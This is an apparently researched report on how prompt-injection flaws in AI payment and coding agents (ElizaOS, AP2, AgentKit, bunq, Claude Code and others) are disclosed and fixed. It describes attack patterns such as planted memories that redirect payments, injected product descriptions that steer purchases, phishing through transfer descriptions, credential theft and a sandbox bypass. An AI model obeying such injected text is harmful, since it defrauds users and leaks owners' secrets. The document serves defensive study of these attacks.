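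After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000. Bilge and Dumitras measured this by counting different malicious files, or variants, and recorded between 183 and 85,000 more of them each day. Criminals often repackage the same attack as a new file to evade detection, so the number of victims may not have risen as much as the number of variants. The researchers doubted that repackaging could explain the whole increase and thought that criminals had also copied proven exploits into other malware.

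Their results are evidence against both secrecy and careless publication. While the flaws were secret, for 312 days on average, a small group of attackers could use them undetected and nobody could defend against them. Disclosure then gave the attack method to everyone else. The average is probably an underestimate, because the records began after some attacks had started. The study's method also missed about eight known zero-day flaws a year, including some that criminals used only against selected targets.

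*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015), by Sabyasachi Mitra and Sam Ransbotham, suggests that some of the increase comes from attacks happening sooner. It compared full and limited disclosure and found that full disclosure made attacks come earlier in the life of the flaw, spread faster and reach more of the potential targets, but did not change the total volume of attacks. Earlier attacks are still worse for the victims if they come before most people have installed the patch.

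### Attacks that come before the patch

Mandiant, a Google-owned security company that investigates break-ins, reports that the mean time to exploit a flaw fell from 63 days in 2018 to -1 day in 2024 and an estimated -7 days in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. In *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026) explains the 2025 figure as a sign that attackers routinely exploit flaws before a patch is available.

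The average time from patch to first exploitation is negative, so it must include some zero-days, which attackers exploited before a patch was available. Flaws first exploited after the patch add a positive number of days. The published summaries do not include the number of zero-days, so the average is not enough to conclude that attackers now react to disclosure almost instantly.

The mean can also fall even if attacks after a patch get no faster. Suppose that attackers exploit eight flaws five days after the patch and two flaws 25 days before it. The mean is (8 × 5 − 2 × 25) / 10 = −1 day. If four of the next year's ten flaws are zero-days, with the same timing, the mean is (6 × 5 − 4 × 25) / 10 = −7 days. The flaws are invented, but the two means match Mandiant's figures for 2024 and 2025.

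A patch or public notice can't have caused an attack that came before both. Mandiant's figures therefore show that secrecy often fails, because attackers already know about the flaw, but not how much harm publication does. For comparison, attacks began before the patch in about 11% of the cases in Kenna's study of flaws from 2019.

Publishing a flaw may attract more attackers even when some are already exploiting it. The three flaws that Mandiant's investigators saw most often in 2025 were all zero-days. One of them was in Microsoft's SharePoint Server. At least two groups exploited it before Microsoft released patches in late July, and three more did so afterwards. Several suspected espionage groups began exploiting a flaw in SAP's NetWeaver only after SAP had patched it.

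Rapid7 (2026), another security company, measured from a flaw's publication instead. The number of newly disclosed severe flaws with confirmed attacks rose from 71 in 2024 to 146 in 2025. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, keeps the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities list of flaws that attackers are known to use. The median time from publication to listing fell from 8.5 days to 5. This interval also shrinks if CISA learns of attacks sooner or adds flaws to the list faster.

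### How long customers take to install a patch

Organisations are taking longer to install patches, while attackers have become faster by most measures. Verizon, the US telecommunications company, publishes a yearly report on data breaches. The 2026 edition gives a median of 43 days to patch a flaw on CISA's list, according to IT Brew's *By the numbers*. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* puts the previous year's figure at 32 days, but describes both figures as means rather than medians.

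The figures draw partly on more than a billion anonymised repair records from the security company Qualys (Abbasi, 2026, *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*). The delays are for flaws that attackers were already known to exploit, which organisations had the most reason to repair quickly.

Insurance Journal's *Verizon DBIR Says Software Vulnerabilities Aren’t Being Patched Quick Enough* (2026) reports that organisations fully repaired only 26% of critical flaws. If that is so, the 43-day median presumably covers only the flaws that organisations finished repairing, because there would be no median if more than half the cases had no end date. A typical flaw on the list therefore stays open somewhere in an organisation for longer than 43 days.

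The workload is one reason. The median organisation had 16 flaws from CISA's list to patch in 2025, up from 11 the year before. According to Verizon's report, there are often more flaws than organisations have time to patch. Another public warning may therefore do little for an organisation with a backlog.

Kenna's Volume 6 shows the same slowdown in patching in older data. Organisations fixed half of the affected machines within about a month of the patch's release, but took five months to reach 80%. A payload published a month after the patch would come out while about half of the machines were still vulnerable.

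### Disclosure deadlines

Finders who practise coordinated disclosure usually set a deadline, so a vendor cannot keep a flaw secret indefinitely. CERT/CC normally publishes 45 days after the first report, even if there is no patch. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives vendors 90 days. If the vendor releases a patch in that time, Project Zero waits another 30 days before publishing the technical details, so customers can install the patch. This policy is often called "90+30".

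Suppose a vendor needs 60 days to write a patch. Under its policy, CERT/CC would publish on day 45, leaving customers exposed without a patch for 15 days unless the deadline made the vendor work faster. Project Zero would publish the details on day 90, a month after the patch. CERT/CC's policy puts more pressure on the vendor but protects its customers less.

The research offers some support for both. Arora's results suggest that vendors move faster after disclosure, but they concern flaws that someone had published, and the threat of publication may have a different effect. Kenna's Volume 7 recommends more time between the patch and the release of exploit code, and praises Project Zero's extra 30 days. But 30 days may be too short, because the median time to repair a known exploited flaw is 43 days.

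AI has called both periods into question. The 90 days make sense if other people are unlikely to find the flaw in the meantime, and the Linux developers no longer assume this for bugs found with AI. The extra 30 days are justified if attackers need the finder's explanation. But if AI can work out an attack from the patch, as Schneier thinks, withholding the details protects customers only from less well-equipped attackers, and it may keep useful information from people who write detection rules.

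Both points favour shorter deadlines. Verizon says attackers are using AI to shrink the time defenders have "from months to mere hours". Mandiant's investigators are more reserved about AI's role. According to Kutscher, they did not regard 2025 as the year when AI directly caused breaches, and they blamed most successful intrusions on human error and organisational failures. However, their evidence covers 2025, and AI systems improved a great deal in 2026.

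Vendors have a reason to ask for longer deadlines, because AI also increases the number of reports they receive. The Center for Internet Security describes backlogs that forced some programmes for reporting flaws to close. Its examples are cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, and a bug bounty (a programme that pays people for reporting flaws) run by HackerOne. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* warns that patching could become unmanageable if AI finds flaws faster than organisations can repair them. Tenable sells products for managing flaws, but the closures suggest the problem is real.

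If the vendor cannot meet a shorter deadline, publication comes before the patch, the order that gave attackers the longest advantage in Kenna's data. A compromise is to set a short deadline for publishing a warning and a workaround, such as a setting that customers can change, and a longer one for publishing the payload. Customers can then protect themselves while the vendor works on the patch. The compromise fails if an attacker with a good AI system can find the flaw from the warning alone.

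### Hosted and self-run agents

How much of this applies to a payment agent depends on who runs it. A vendor can change a hosted agent for everyone at once because it runs on the vendor's servers. A self-run agent runs on the operator's own computer, so the operator has to install each update.

Kenna's Volume 7 reports that organisations repaired half of their flaws in Google and Microsoft products within about 22 days, but needed about 900 days for Linux and SAP software. Attacker activity varied much less between vendors than repair times did. The analysts attributed the faster repairs at Google and Microsoft to well-organised disclosure and frequent automatic updates. Those products run largely on customers' machines, so a hosted agent should take less than 22 days to repair once the vendor has a fix.

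#### Hosted agents

Customers of a hosted agent don't need weeks to install a fix, so the main delay is the time the vendor takes to write and test it. The research on vendors is therefore the most relevant. If publicity still works as it did in the early 2000s, the possibility of disclosure should encourage a vendor to act.

The honeypot study's findings about patches are less relevant here, because attackers cannot download a change made on the vendor's servers. They can still test the agent from their own account and see that an old injection no longer works, but they learn less from this than they would from the patch's code.

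Project Zero waits 30 days after a fix to give customers time to install the patch, but a hosted agent's customers have nothing to install. Some delay may still be useful if other companies' agents share the weakness. The finder then needs to know how long those companies will take to fix it, and the first vendor's speed is little help in estimating that.

#### Self-run agents

Fixing a self-run agent involves all the delays of fixing ordinary software, because the operator has to hear about the fix, decide that it matters and install it. Publishing the fix early therefore helps. But publishing the payload early is dangerous because, as in Kenna's data, many operators will still be running the old version.

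The figures for ordinary software may be too optimistic for small operators. The organisations in the Kenna study used a product that tracked flaws in their software. A small firm that runs an agent to pay its invoices may have neither such a product nor anyone assigned to read advisories. Even a firm with security tools may get no alert if the flaw has no CVE.

The vendor can reduce the delay by turning on automatic updates. These are risky for software that moves money, because an update can break a working payment process, and anyone who takes over the update system can attack every agent at once. But an operator who declines automatic updates needs another way to learn quickly that an agent has become unsafe.

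#### Agents with parts in both places

Many agents fall between the two types. An operator may run the agent software on its own computer while the language model runs on the model maker's servers and a payment company hosts the wallet. If the model maker trains the model to resist an attack, the improvement can reach all operators at once, but each operator has to install a fix to the agent software, such as a new check on payees. Before choosing a deadline, the finder therefore has to work out which part needs to change.

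The payment company may be able to act first. It can block a thief's account or lower a limit for all its customers while operators are still installing the new software. This doesn't repair the agent, but it gives operators more time, and a finder could reasonably withhold the payload until the payment company has acted.

#### Where the comparison breaks down

In the software studies, a flaw counts as fixed once an organisation has installed the patch. Prompt injection may have no complete fix, so a disclosure deadline tied to the release of a patch could expire while the agent is still vulnerable to the same attack pattern.

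The figures on exploit code are also hard to apply to prompt injection. Writing an exploit for ordinary software can take considerable skill, and public code saves attackers that work. A published injection saves skilled thieves little work, but unskilled thieves can easily copy it. The ratio of 15 in Kenna's study could therefore be too high for skilled thieves and too low for unskilled ones.

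## Flaws that researchers reported in payment agents: ElizaOS, AP2, AgentKit and bunq

Between March 2025 and April 2026, researchers published prompt injection flaws in four systems that handle money. ElizaOS and Coinbase's AgentKit are toolkits for building agents, which developers usually run themselves. AP2 is Google's protocol for purchases by agents. The bank bunq hosts an AI assistant in its own app. All the attacks were the researchers' own tests, and none of the publications reports a theft by the same method. The publications therefore offer evidence about what researchers reveal and how vendors respond, but not about how many thefts follow.

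### ElizaOS: working attacks and a benchmark

ElizaOS is open-source software for building agents that trade cryptocurrency, post on social media and talk to users. *AI Agents in Cryptoland* (Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that bots built with it managed more than $25 million. The researchers, from Princeton University and the Sentient Foundation, chose ElizaOS because it was the most popular open-source framework for crypto agents, Sentient co-founder Himanshu Tyagi said in Tech Brew's *AI agents may be vulnerable to financial attacks*.

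An ElizaOS agent kept one memory for all its users across all platforms, and neither the software nor the model checked who had written an entry. In the main experiment, a stranger's text on the chat service Discord later changed the recipient of a payment that someone else requested on X, an attack called stored-memory injection. The researchers ran that experiment on a test network, where coins have no value, but the paper also links to a payment made through prompt injection on Ethereum's main network.

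Patlan and colleagues describe everything the model reads as its context, c = (p, d, k, h). Here p is the user's prompt, d is outside data such as web pages, k is fixed knowledge from the developer, and h is the history of earlier conversations. Direct injection changes p, indirect injection changes d, and stored-memory injection changes h. They define an agent as safe if

P(a | c) ≤ ε for every action a that is not authorised in context c

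where ε is a negligible probability. A payment agent needs a very small ε, because a thief can repeat an attack cheaply. If it obeyed one injection in a thousand, 10,000 attempts would produce about ten thefts.

Patlan and colleagues made the paper public on 21 March 2025. It names ElizaOS, explains the attack pattern, proposes remedies and includes working payloads. They do not mention telling ElizaOS's developers beforehand, so this was full disclosure unless they gave a private warning that the paper omits. A later version for a 2026 conference, *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* by Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, links to their benchmark code.

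#### What the benchmark measured

The benchmark, CrAIBench, contains 166 tasks and 685 attack cases. The tasks are things a crypto agent might do for its owner, such as trading, transferring coins or voting on a proposal. Each attack case is an attempt to make the agent do something else, such as send coins to a different recipient. The researchers tested four commercial models on 135 of the tasks, all with several steps, under three sets of standing instructions. The default set only marked retrieved text as data, the security set also warned about harmful instructions, and the confirmation set told the model to ask before any financial transaction.

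The results for trading tasks show how differently the two kinds of injection behaved.

| Model and instructions | Ordinary tasks completed, of 78 | Indirect injections that worked | Stored-memory injections that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, default | 68 | 75% | 96% |
| GPT-4o, security | 71 | 22% | 74% |
| GPT-4o, confirmation | 11 | 4% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, default | 74 | 0.8% | 74% |
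| Claude Sonnet 3.7, security | 73 | 0.3% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, confirmation | 61 | 0.2% | 36% |

Claude Sonnet 3.7, the strongest of the four models, resisted nearly every indirect injection, but it still followed 55.1% of the planted memories across all the multi-step cases and all three sets of instructions. The confirmation instructions gave the best protection against planted memories in these tasks, but with them GPT-4o completed 11 ordinary tasks instead of 68. Some of that drop may be an artefact of the test, because an agent that pauses for an answer fails the task if nobody can give one.

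The high success rates for stored-memory injection come from a benchmark that gives the model the planted text as a memory the agent has already retrieved. In a real attack, a thief must first get the text into the agent's memory, and the agent must then retrieve it at the right time. If only half of the attempts got that far, a 55% success rate would fall to about 28%. Getting the text into memory was easy in ElizaOS, because the software saved the whole conversation history.

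For the 2026 version, Patlan and colleagues tested three products that detect prompt injection. The best one missed about half of the planted memories, and another raised false alarms on 40% of ordinary tasks. They suspect that the detectors look for instructions, whereas a planted memory resembles a record of something the agent has already dealt with.

#### Training a model on the attacks

The researchers also trained Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, to resist stored-memory injection. Their training set had 2,199 blockchain requests with added attacks and 3,000 harmless tasks. They tested the model on the benchmark's 31 single-step tasks, with 121 attacks. Training reduced the number of attacks that worked from 103 (85.1%) to two (1.7%).

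Defensive instructions in the prompt stopped only about 30% of the attacks, and 67 still worked. Under attack, the model also carried out the user's request correctly less often with these instructions (19% of cases) than without them (45%) or after training (85%).

When the researchers trained the model only on its final responses, without the worked reasoning, 8.3% of the attacks still succeeded. Training it only on attacks made it worse at ordinary tasks.

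The result was encouraging for 2025, but it covers one small model and simple tasks. The training and test attacks were of the same class, and nobody redesigned the attacks to defeat the trained model. In *When Your AI Assistant Gets Gaslit*, Princeton's account of the study for general readers, d'Oleire Uquillas writes that it is unclear whether the training would hold up in more complex situations. All the models in the study are now well behind the best available, so its percentages are a poor guide to current agents.

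#### The creator's reply

Shaw Walters, who created ElizaOS, responded in a May 2025 email to the news site Ars Technica. Creative Collaboration's *New attack can steal cryptocurrency by planting false memories in AI chatbots* (2025) reproduces the exchange. Walters compared an agent to a web page with many buttons. He said the people who run it should decide which buttons the public may press by giving the agent a short list of approved actions. He considered the attack "somewhat moot" once an operator had added access control, which he said the latest version addressed. He expected the problem to become harder when agents get direct control of a computer.

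Atharv Singh Patlan, the lead author, replied that controls on who may request a payment would not stop the attack. The planted memory takes effect only when an authorised person requests a payment, and changes where the money goes.

Patlan's objection is correct if the operator's list simply contains "transfer", but not if it contains "transfer to these three addresses", because the thief's address is not among them. The paper itself suggests a fixed list of approved addresses, but notes that this would be impractical for owners who often pay new people. Another suggestion is that the owner confirm each payment by email or telephone. The owner then has to see and check the address, since d'Oleire Uquillas reports that agents in the study would ask for permission and still use the thief's address.

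#### What changed in the software

Later versions of ElizaOS can give each user a trust score and refuse sensitive actions to users who score too low. According to ElizaOS's *Trust (runtime)*, operators have to switch this on. It should prevent a stranger from ordering a payment, but it would answer Patlan's objection only if it also kept the stranger's text from influencing a trusted user's payment. ElizaOS's security documentation also lists protections for wallet keys, but Patlan and colleagues had already found that the model could not reach the keys. Neither document links these features to the paper, so it is unclear whether publication led to them.

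ElizaOS handled an ordinary software flaw more conventionally. In December 2025, ElizaOS (2025) warned that versions 1.6.4 to 1.6.5-alpha.7 let attackers extract agents' secrets, and told users to install 1.6.5-alpha.8 or later. Operators could do this without understanding the attack, whereas the paper on stored-memory injection offered no fixed version to install.

Vendors can sometimes issue this kind of notice for stored-memory injection too. Spring's *CVE-2026-41713* (2026) covers a flaw in Spring AI, another toolkit for AI applications, that could let text in the conversation memory manipulate the model later. Spring rated the flaw high severity, listed the affected versions and named two fixed ones, 1.0.7 and 1.1.6. Because the flaw has a CVE, security tools can flag it.

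### AP2: a valid signature on an unwanted purchase

Google announced AP2, the Agent Payments Protocol, in 2025. It relies on mandates, which are digitally signed records of what a user has authorised. An intent mandate records what the user wants, a cart mandate records the chosen items and price, and a payment mandate authorises the payment. The user approves each one. The seller can then verify that the user signed them and that nobody has altered them since.

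A signature cannot show why an item ended up in the cart. Suppose a customer asks for comfortable walking shoes under $100. The agent reads 20 product descriptions, and one contains text that leads it to recommend that seller's shoes, which are $95 and uncomfortable. The customer trusts the recommendation and signs. Every check succeeds because the customer did approve the purchase, even though they would have chosen different shoes if the agent had compared the products fairly.

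In January 2026, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta tested this in *Whispers of Wealth*. They built a shopping system to AP2's specification with four agents, all running Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked it for basketball shoes for outdoor use. In ten trials without an attack, the system recommended sensible products. In ten trials with an injection in a product description, it ranked the attacker's product first every time. The ranking clearly contradicted the user's request in six of these trials. In the other four, the product partly matched the request, so it was harder to tell how much the injection had mattered.

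In a second test, the attacker was a user who tried to make the agent that holds payment details reveal another customer's data. This worked in two of ten trials, and in three more the system partly attempted to reveal the data.

Ten trials are too few to estimate success rates precisely. An attack that works 74% of the time would succeed in all ten trials in about one experiment out of twenty. The second attack succeeded in two of ten trials, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. But in the shopping test, the difference between no successes and ten is too large to attribute to chance.

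Whether the fault lies in AP2 is harder to decide. The researchers tested agents they had built themselves, with invented customer data. In the second attack, the system accepted a user's claim to be someone else without checking it again. A company could prevent this with an ordinary login check outside the model and still follow AP2. The shopping attack comes closer to showing a limit of the protocol, because no signature can certify that a recommendation was honest.

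The harm also differs from that of the ElizaOS attack. A dishonest seller gets a sale it did not deserve, but the customer sees the item and the price before signing and receives the goods. The customer would lose that chance to check if the agent shopped unattended. Sellers have a reason to try this on a large scale because they already compete for the top position in search results.

Debi and colleagues do not mention notifying Google before publication or report any response from the company. They named the protocol and the model, described both attack patterns and illustrated the kind of text they had injected. They recommend general remedies, with detectors to filter outside text before the model reads it and a separate program to check access to sensitive data after the model has decided what to do. They report no change to AP2, and owners had no update to install.

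### AgentKit: two articles about one flaw

AgentKit is a Coinbase toolkit that connects a language model to a cryptocurrency wallet. A researcher who publishes as x402warden reported a flaw in it through HackerOne on 24 February 2026. According to x402warden's *Coinbase AgentKit Prompt Injection* (2026), Coinbase confirmed the flaw, rated it medium severity and paid a bounty of $2,000.

AgentKit carried out sensitive actions as soon as the model selected them, with no built-in step for a person to refuse. An attacker who could influence the model could therefore make the agent send coins or give another address permission to spend an almost unlimited amount of a token. Some of the agent's tools could also log in to other computers and run commands there. x402warden followed the pattern in Coinbase's introductory guide, so other developers who used the guide may have built agents with the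 same weakness.

x402warden emphasises that the report came 13 days after Coinbase launched Agentic Wallets. But this interval does not show how fast someone found a flaw in the new wallets, because the flaw was in AgentKit. BlockEden.xyz (2026) describes AgentKit as Coinbase's original toolkit and Agentic Wallets as a later design that changed how agents hold keys.

#### The dispute over severity

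x402warden thought that medium was too low, because the flaw could lead from a stolen payment to control of other computers. The researcher also found that the AgentKit component for x402 payments contained a warning about skipping confirmation, while the more sensitive wallet components had no equivalent. In x402warden's view, Coinbase had understood the risk in one place and failed to apply the lesson elsewhere.

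Coinbase's rating can also be defended. In the published demonstration, the instruction to pay arrived as an ordinary user message. If only the owner can send such messages, the agent has done what its owner asked. The flaw is serious for an agent that strangers can talk to, such as a public chatbot with a wallet. It could be equally serious for an agent that reads strangers' web pages, but the demonstration did not test whether text on a page would have the same effect. x402warden does not give Coinbase's reasons for the rating.

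#### What each article revealed

x402warden's account of the disclosure ends with a request to publish, made after Coinbase's time to respond had run out "without objection". The article came out on 11 April, 46 days after the report. That is one day longer than CERT/CC normally waits, and about half of Project Zero's 90 days.

A second article has the same date. x402warden's *Prompt Injection in Agentic Payment Frameworks* (2026) describes the same research without naming Coinbase or AgentKit.

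| Detail | Article that names Coinbase | Article without the name |
|---|---|---|
| Product | AgentKit | "Agentic payment frameworks" |
| History of the report | Dates, bounty and severity rating | A vendor accepted the report and paid a bounty |
| Payload and code | Yes | No |
| Attack pattern | Yes | Yes, with more on the possible consequences |
| Remedies | Five measures | The same five and four more |

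The five shared measures include having a person confirm every payment, listing the tools each agent may use, and using safer settings in introductory guides. The longer article also recommends limiting how often an agent can pay, recording every tool it uses, reviewing those tools regularly, and disallowing remote login for payment agents.

The second article is close to a good example of how to publish an attack pattern. A developer who uses a competing toolkit can learn as much from it as from the first, and perhaps more, but an AgentKit owner may not realise that the warning applies to them. Omitting the vendor's name protects Coinbase very little while the first article is available, because the two share whole sentences and anyone who reads both can identify the vendor. It is unclear whether x402warden meant one to replace the other.

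Publishing the payload probably helped thieves very little, because it was a plain request that almost anyone could have written. It also let readers judge the severity dispute for themselves, since only the payload showed that the instruction came in the user's own message.

#### Whether Coinbase fixed it

The article that names Coinbase mentions no fix and lists the CVE as pending. Coinbase does not appear to have published its own account, and no CVE appears to have been assigned. The title of Rudneva's *Coinbase's AgentKit Vulnerability Enables Prompt Injection Attacks; Patch Released to Mitigate Risks* announces a patch, but the article is a secondary account, and neither of x402warden's articles supports the claim. People running AgentKit therefore had a good description of the danger but no version confirmed to fix it.

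CraftedSignal (2026), a threat feed, made poor use of the disclosure. It turned x402warden's article into two detection rules and two indicators of compromise. The indicators are the web addresses of the article and of a Reddit thread about it. Blocking them would keep a firm's staff from reading about the flaw but would not stop any thefts. The article could not supply useful indicators because there was no real attacker to trace.

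One of the detection rules searches web server logs for suspicious words in requested URLs, and the other looks for unusual kinds of request. Neither would normally catch an injection in a chat message or on a page that the agent reads. The rules may catch clumsy probing of a public server, but an owner who relied on them could miss the attack that x402warden demonstrated.

### bunq: publication after the repair

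The bank bunq has more than 20 million customers and an AI assistant in its app that answers questions about their accounts. Vissers and Van hamme (2026) reported a flaw in the assistant in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, a case study published on 29 April 2026. They wrote it for Blue41, which sells security for AI systems.

The flaw was an indirect prompt injection through a bank transfer's description, which the sender writes and the assistant reads when a customer asks about recent transactions. In a controlled demonstration, a €0.02 transfer led the assistant to show the customer a phishing message that looked like a request from the bank to log in again. The message could mention real transactions, which would make it more convincing than most phishing emails.

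No money left the customer's account in the demonstration. A thief would have needed the customer to believe the message and hand over their login details. Vissers and Van hamme do not claim that the assistant could make payments, so it may not have been a payment agent. They argue that the same weakness would be more dangerous in an assistant that could make payments.

The attack is cheap compared with most fraud. Sending €0.02 to 50,000 customers would cost €1,000. But it leaves better evidence than a malicious web page, because every transfer comes from a bank account. A bank should also notice an account that pays thousands of strangers two cents each.

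#### How the bank responded

Blue41 reported the flaw to bunq before making it public. It discussed possible remedies with the bank, including showing the assistant less text from strangers, separating data from instructions, restricting links in its answers and monitoring its behaviour. It then helped check that the chosen remedies worked. The case study does not say which remedies bunq adopted. It also gives no date for the report or the repair, so readers cannot tell from it how quickly bunq acted.

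Vissers and Van hamme write that the changes "effectively resolved the vulnerability", but also that no single control solves indirect prompt injection. Both statements can be true if the tests showed that the demonstrated attack had stopped working, because such tests would not prove that every reworded version fails. Restricting links would protect more broadly, because a deceived assistant would find it harder to send customers to a thief's website, however the injection was worded.

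The case study omits the payload, with good reason. bunq's existing filters caught a crude injection but let a carefully written one through. Publishing a working payload would have saved thieves the effort of writing one, and they could have tried it on other banks with similar assistants. Those banks could learn which text to distrust from the attack pattern alone.

Blue41 sells to companies that worry about their AI assistants, and its case study concludes that filters alone are inadequate and that companies need several layers of protection, including monitoring. This agrees with the ElizaOS results, where detectors also missed many attacks. But the whole account comes from Blue41, which had commercial reasons to present the flaw as serious, the problem as widespread and its customer as having acted responsibly.

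Some bunq customers may have received a similar phishing message before the repair. bunq could look for such cases by searching old transfer descriptions, but the case study does not mention a search or a notice to customers.

### What defenders could do with each publication

All four cases support David C's advice that developers put fixed rules outside the model. The most useful check for ElizaOS is on the recipient's address. For AgentKit, it is a person's approval of the payment, and for AP2's payment details, it is an ordinary identity check. bunq needed limits on what its assistant reads and which links it can show. A developer could have added any of these protections after reading the attack pattern, without seeing the payload.

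The AgentKit article that named Coinbase was the most useful publication for owners. After reading it, an owner could immediately require approval for payments, remove remote login and keep strangers from talking to the agent. ElizaOS operators could restrict payments to known addresses. The AP2 study gave shoppers a reason to compare the cart with what they had asked for, but few shoppers will read it, and they may not know their agent uses AP2.

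The ElizaOS study was most useful to model makers, because it supplied hundreds of attacks that they could run automatically. Its training result is probably the best evidence in these cases that payloads help defenders. But Patlan and colleagues trained the model on attacks they had written themselves, so the result did not depend on the payloads being published.

Sending the collection privately to the large model makers might have achieved most of the benefit, but it would have left out smaller developers and other researchers. ElizaOS is open source and works with many models, so the team could not have listed everyone who might want to test an agent. A benchmark can serve those people even if it runs only in a simulated environment. Patlan and colleagues also published attacks that worked on the real software. Those were more useful to a thief than the benchmark, and a defender could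 have understood the flaw without their exact wording.

Defenders can also use payloads to check a repair. Anyone can run CrAIBench against a new model and see how many attacks still succeed. Outsiders have to trust bunq and Blue41 about whether the bank's assistant is now safe. An independent tester could check it without the payload becoming public, if bunq and Blue41 shared the payload in confidence and let the tester publish the result.

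## How AI companies receive and announce reports of injection

Aonan Guan, a security engineer, used prompt injection to take over three AI agents that work inside code repositories and make them reveal credentials. The agents belonged to Anthropic, Google and GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting site. Guan reported the flaws privately, and all three companies confirmed them and paid bounties. *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026) reported on 15 April 2026 that none of the companies had assigned a CVE or published an advisory.

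These agents start work when someone proposes a change to a project's code or reports a problem with it, which anyone can do in a public repository. In Guan's tests, the agents followed instructions in what the person wrote and posted the project's keys where the attacker could read them. Anthropic's and Google's agents did this without any action by the project's owners, but someone had to assign the task to GitHub's agent.

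Guan reported the flaw in Anthropic's agent in October 2025. Anthropic asked whether the attack could steal credentials, and Guan showed that it could. In November the company paid $100 and raised the flaw's severity rating from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10. Guan and researchers from Johns Hopkins University then found similar flaws in the other two agents. Google paid $1,337. GitHub at first called the problem a known issue that it could not reproduce, but paid $500 in March 2026. The three bounties totaled $1,937, slightly less than Coinbase paid for the AgentKit flaw, which it rated only medium severity.

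Google and Anthropic made narrow repairs. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, Google added protective instructions to the model's prompt but left the agent with the same tools. Anthropic blocked one tool. Guan thought a reworded attack would still work, though he had not tried a full attack since the repair. GitHub classified the flaw as a known limitation of the architecture.

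### Users on old versions

A project can tell GitHub to keep using one version of an agent. This is good practice because a thief who takes over the agent's update system then can't reach the project, but the project also misses fixes until someone changes the version. Guan told Lyons that some users were certainly still on vulnerable versions and might never learn of the danger, or of an attack already under way.

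A CVE would have reached some users automatically through their security scanners. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* adds that security teams had no advisory to track.

Anthropic's documentation warns that the agent is "not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and recommends that a person approve work from outside contributors before the agent runs. That is a good remedy, and owners could apply it without new software. But Anthropic had not announced that anyone had shown the attack to work, and a developer who installed the agent in September 2025 had little reason to read the documentation again in November. A general caution is also less urgent than news that someone has stolen keys in a test.

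None of the three companies answered Lyons's questions, so their reasons are partly guesswork. They may have thought an advisory would promise too much, since telling owners to install a new version is misleading if a thief can get past the repair by rewording the attack. GitHub classified the weakness as part of the design and not a defect to announce, which supports this explanation. An advisory can still tell owners to change a setting, and they need that advice most when no complete repair exists.

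### From leaked keys to stolen money

Guan believes that the attack pattern applies to any agent that reads untrusted text while it has access to tools and secrets. A payment agent fits that description because it reads invoices or product pages from strangers and has access to a payment tool, which is its most dangerous tool.

Stolen credentials can also cost money directly. An API key is a secret code that lets a program use a service, which then bills the key's owner. Someone who steals a key for an AI model can run up charges for the owner, and someone who steals a key for a payment service may be able to do more damage.

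Leaked keys and stolen payments differ mainly in what owners can do when they hear late. If a project's owners learn that their agent may have leaked a key, they can replace the key, which stops any thief who has not yet used it. Owners who learn late about a completed payment can't prevent it, but they can look for payments to strangers, stop any that recur and ask the card company for a refund. Refund procedures have time limits, so a quiet fix prevents later thefts but can leave earlier victims unaware until it is too late to recover their money.

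Microsoft (2026) recommends that an automated AI process never combine all three of untrusted input, access to secrets or sensitive systems, and the power to change things or communicate with the outside. The rule applies to both kinds of agent, and a coding agent can often do without one of the three. For a shopping agent, the rule is as awkward as David C's similar one, so the agent's owner has to restrict the payment itself by capping it or requiring approval.

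### What the companies have announced since

Google published an advisory nine days after Lyons's article. GitHub Advisory Database's *Gemini CLI* (2026) rates the flaw at the maximum severity of 10 and covers both Google's coding agent Gemini CLI and the version that runs on GitHub. A CVE for the same two products followed on 24 June. The fixed versions are 0.39.1 for Gemini CLI and 0.1.22 for the GitHub version, according to *CVE-2026-12537* (2026) from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute.

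These notices do not show that Google reconsidered Guan's report. CVE Program's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026) credits two other people, Elad Meged of the security company Novee and Devansh Batham. The flaw was also more conventional. A malicious settings file let an attacker run commands before the agent's protections had started. An owner who updated because of the CVE would have fixed that flaw but might have remained exposed to an injection like Guan's.

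Anthropic's response to later reports was mixed. Microsoft's security researchers found another way to steal keys through Claude Code's GitHub agent and reported it on 29 April 2026. Anthropic released a fix six days later, and Microsoft published a detailed account on 5 June. That gave users 31 days to update, close to the 30 that Project Zero allows. But according to trackr.live's *One GitHub Issue, Production Credentials*, this flaw didn't have a CVE either, and neither did a related one found by the researcher RyotaK. Users had to update two components to be safe from both.

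On 17 June, Anthropic assigned a CVE to a flaw that let injected text send data out of Claude Code through a website the program had approved in advance (GitLab Advisory Database, *CVE-2026-54316*, 2026). Novee's researchers had reported the flaw. *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) says that Anthropic issued several patches during the disclosure process before it assigned the CVE. Novee also reported a flaw in how OpenAI's own repository used its coding agent, Codex. OpenAI reorganised its process and documented the file involved as untrusted input. Underhill mentions no CVE in that case. The researchers warned that other organisations with similar arrangements might still be vulnerable.

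Attackers were already interested in such agents. Microsoft began its research after it saw attempted injections in public repositories that used AI agents from several vendors. One person seemed to be testing payloads on a copy of a well-known documentation project. Microsoft does not date these attempts, so they may have begun before Guan's publication in April or because of it. Either way, by June some of the attackers knew more than an owner who had heard nothing from the vendor.

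#### A flaw that Anthropic found first

Guan made a second complaint in May 2026. Claude Code has a sandbox, a set of restrictions that should stop the agent from contacting websites the user has not approved. Guan reported a way around it, and Anthropic marked the report as a duplicate. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* gives the company's explanation that its own security team had already found the flaw. Anthropic put the fix in public code on 27 March and shipped it on 31 March, before Guan's report arrived on 3 April.

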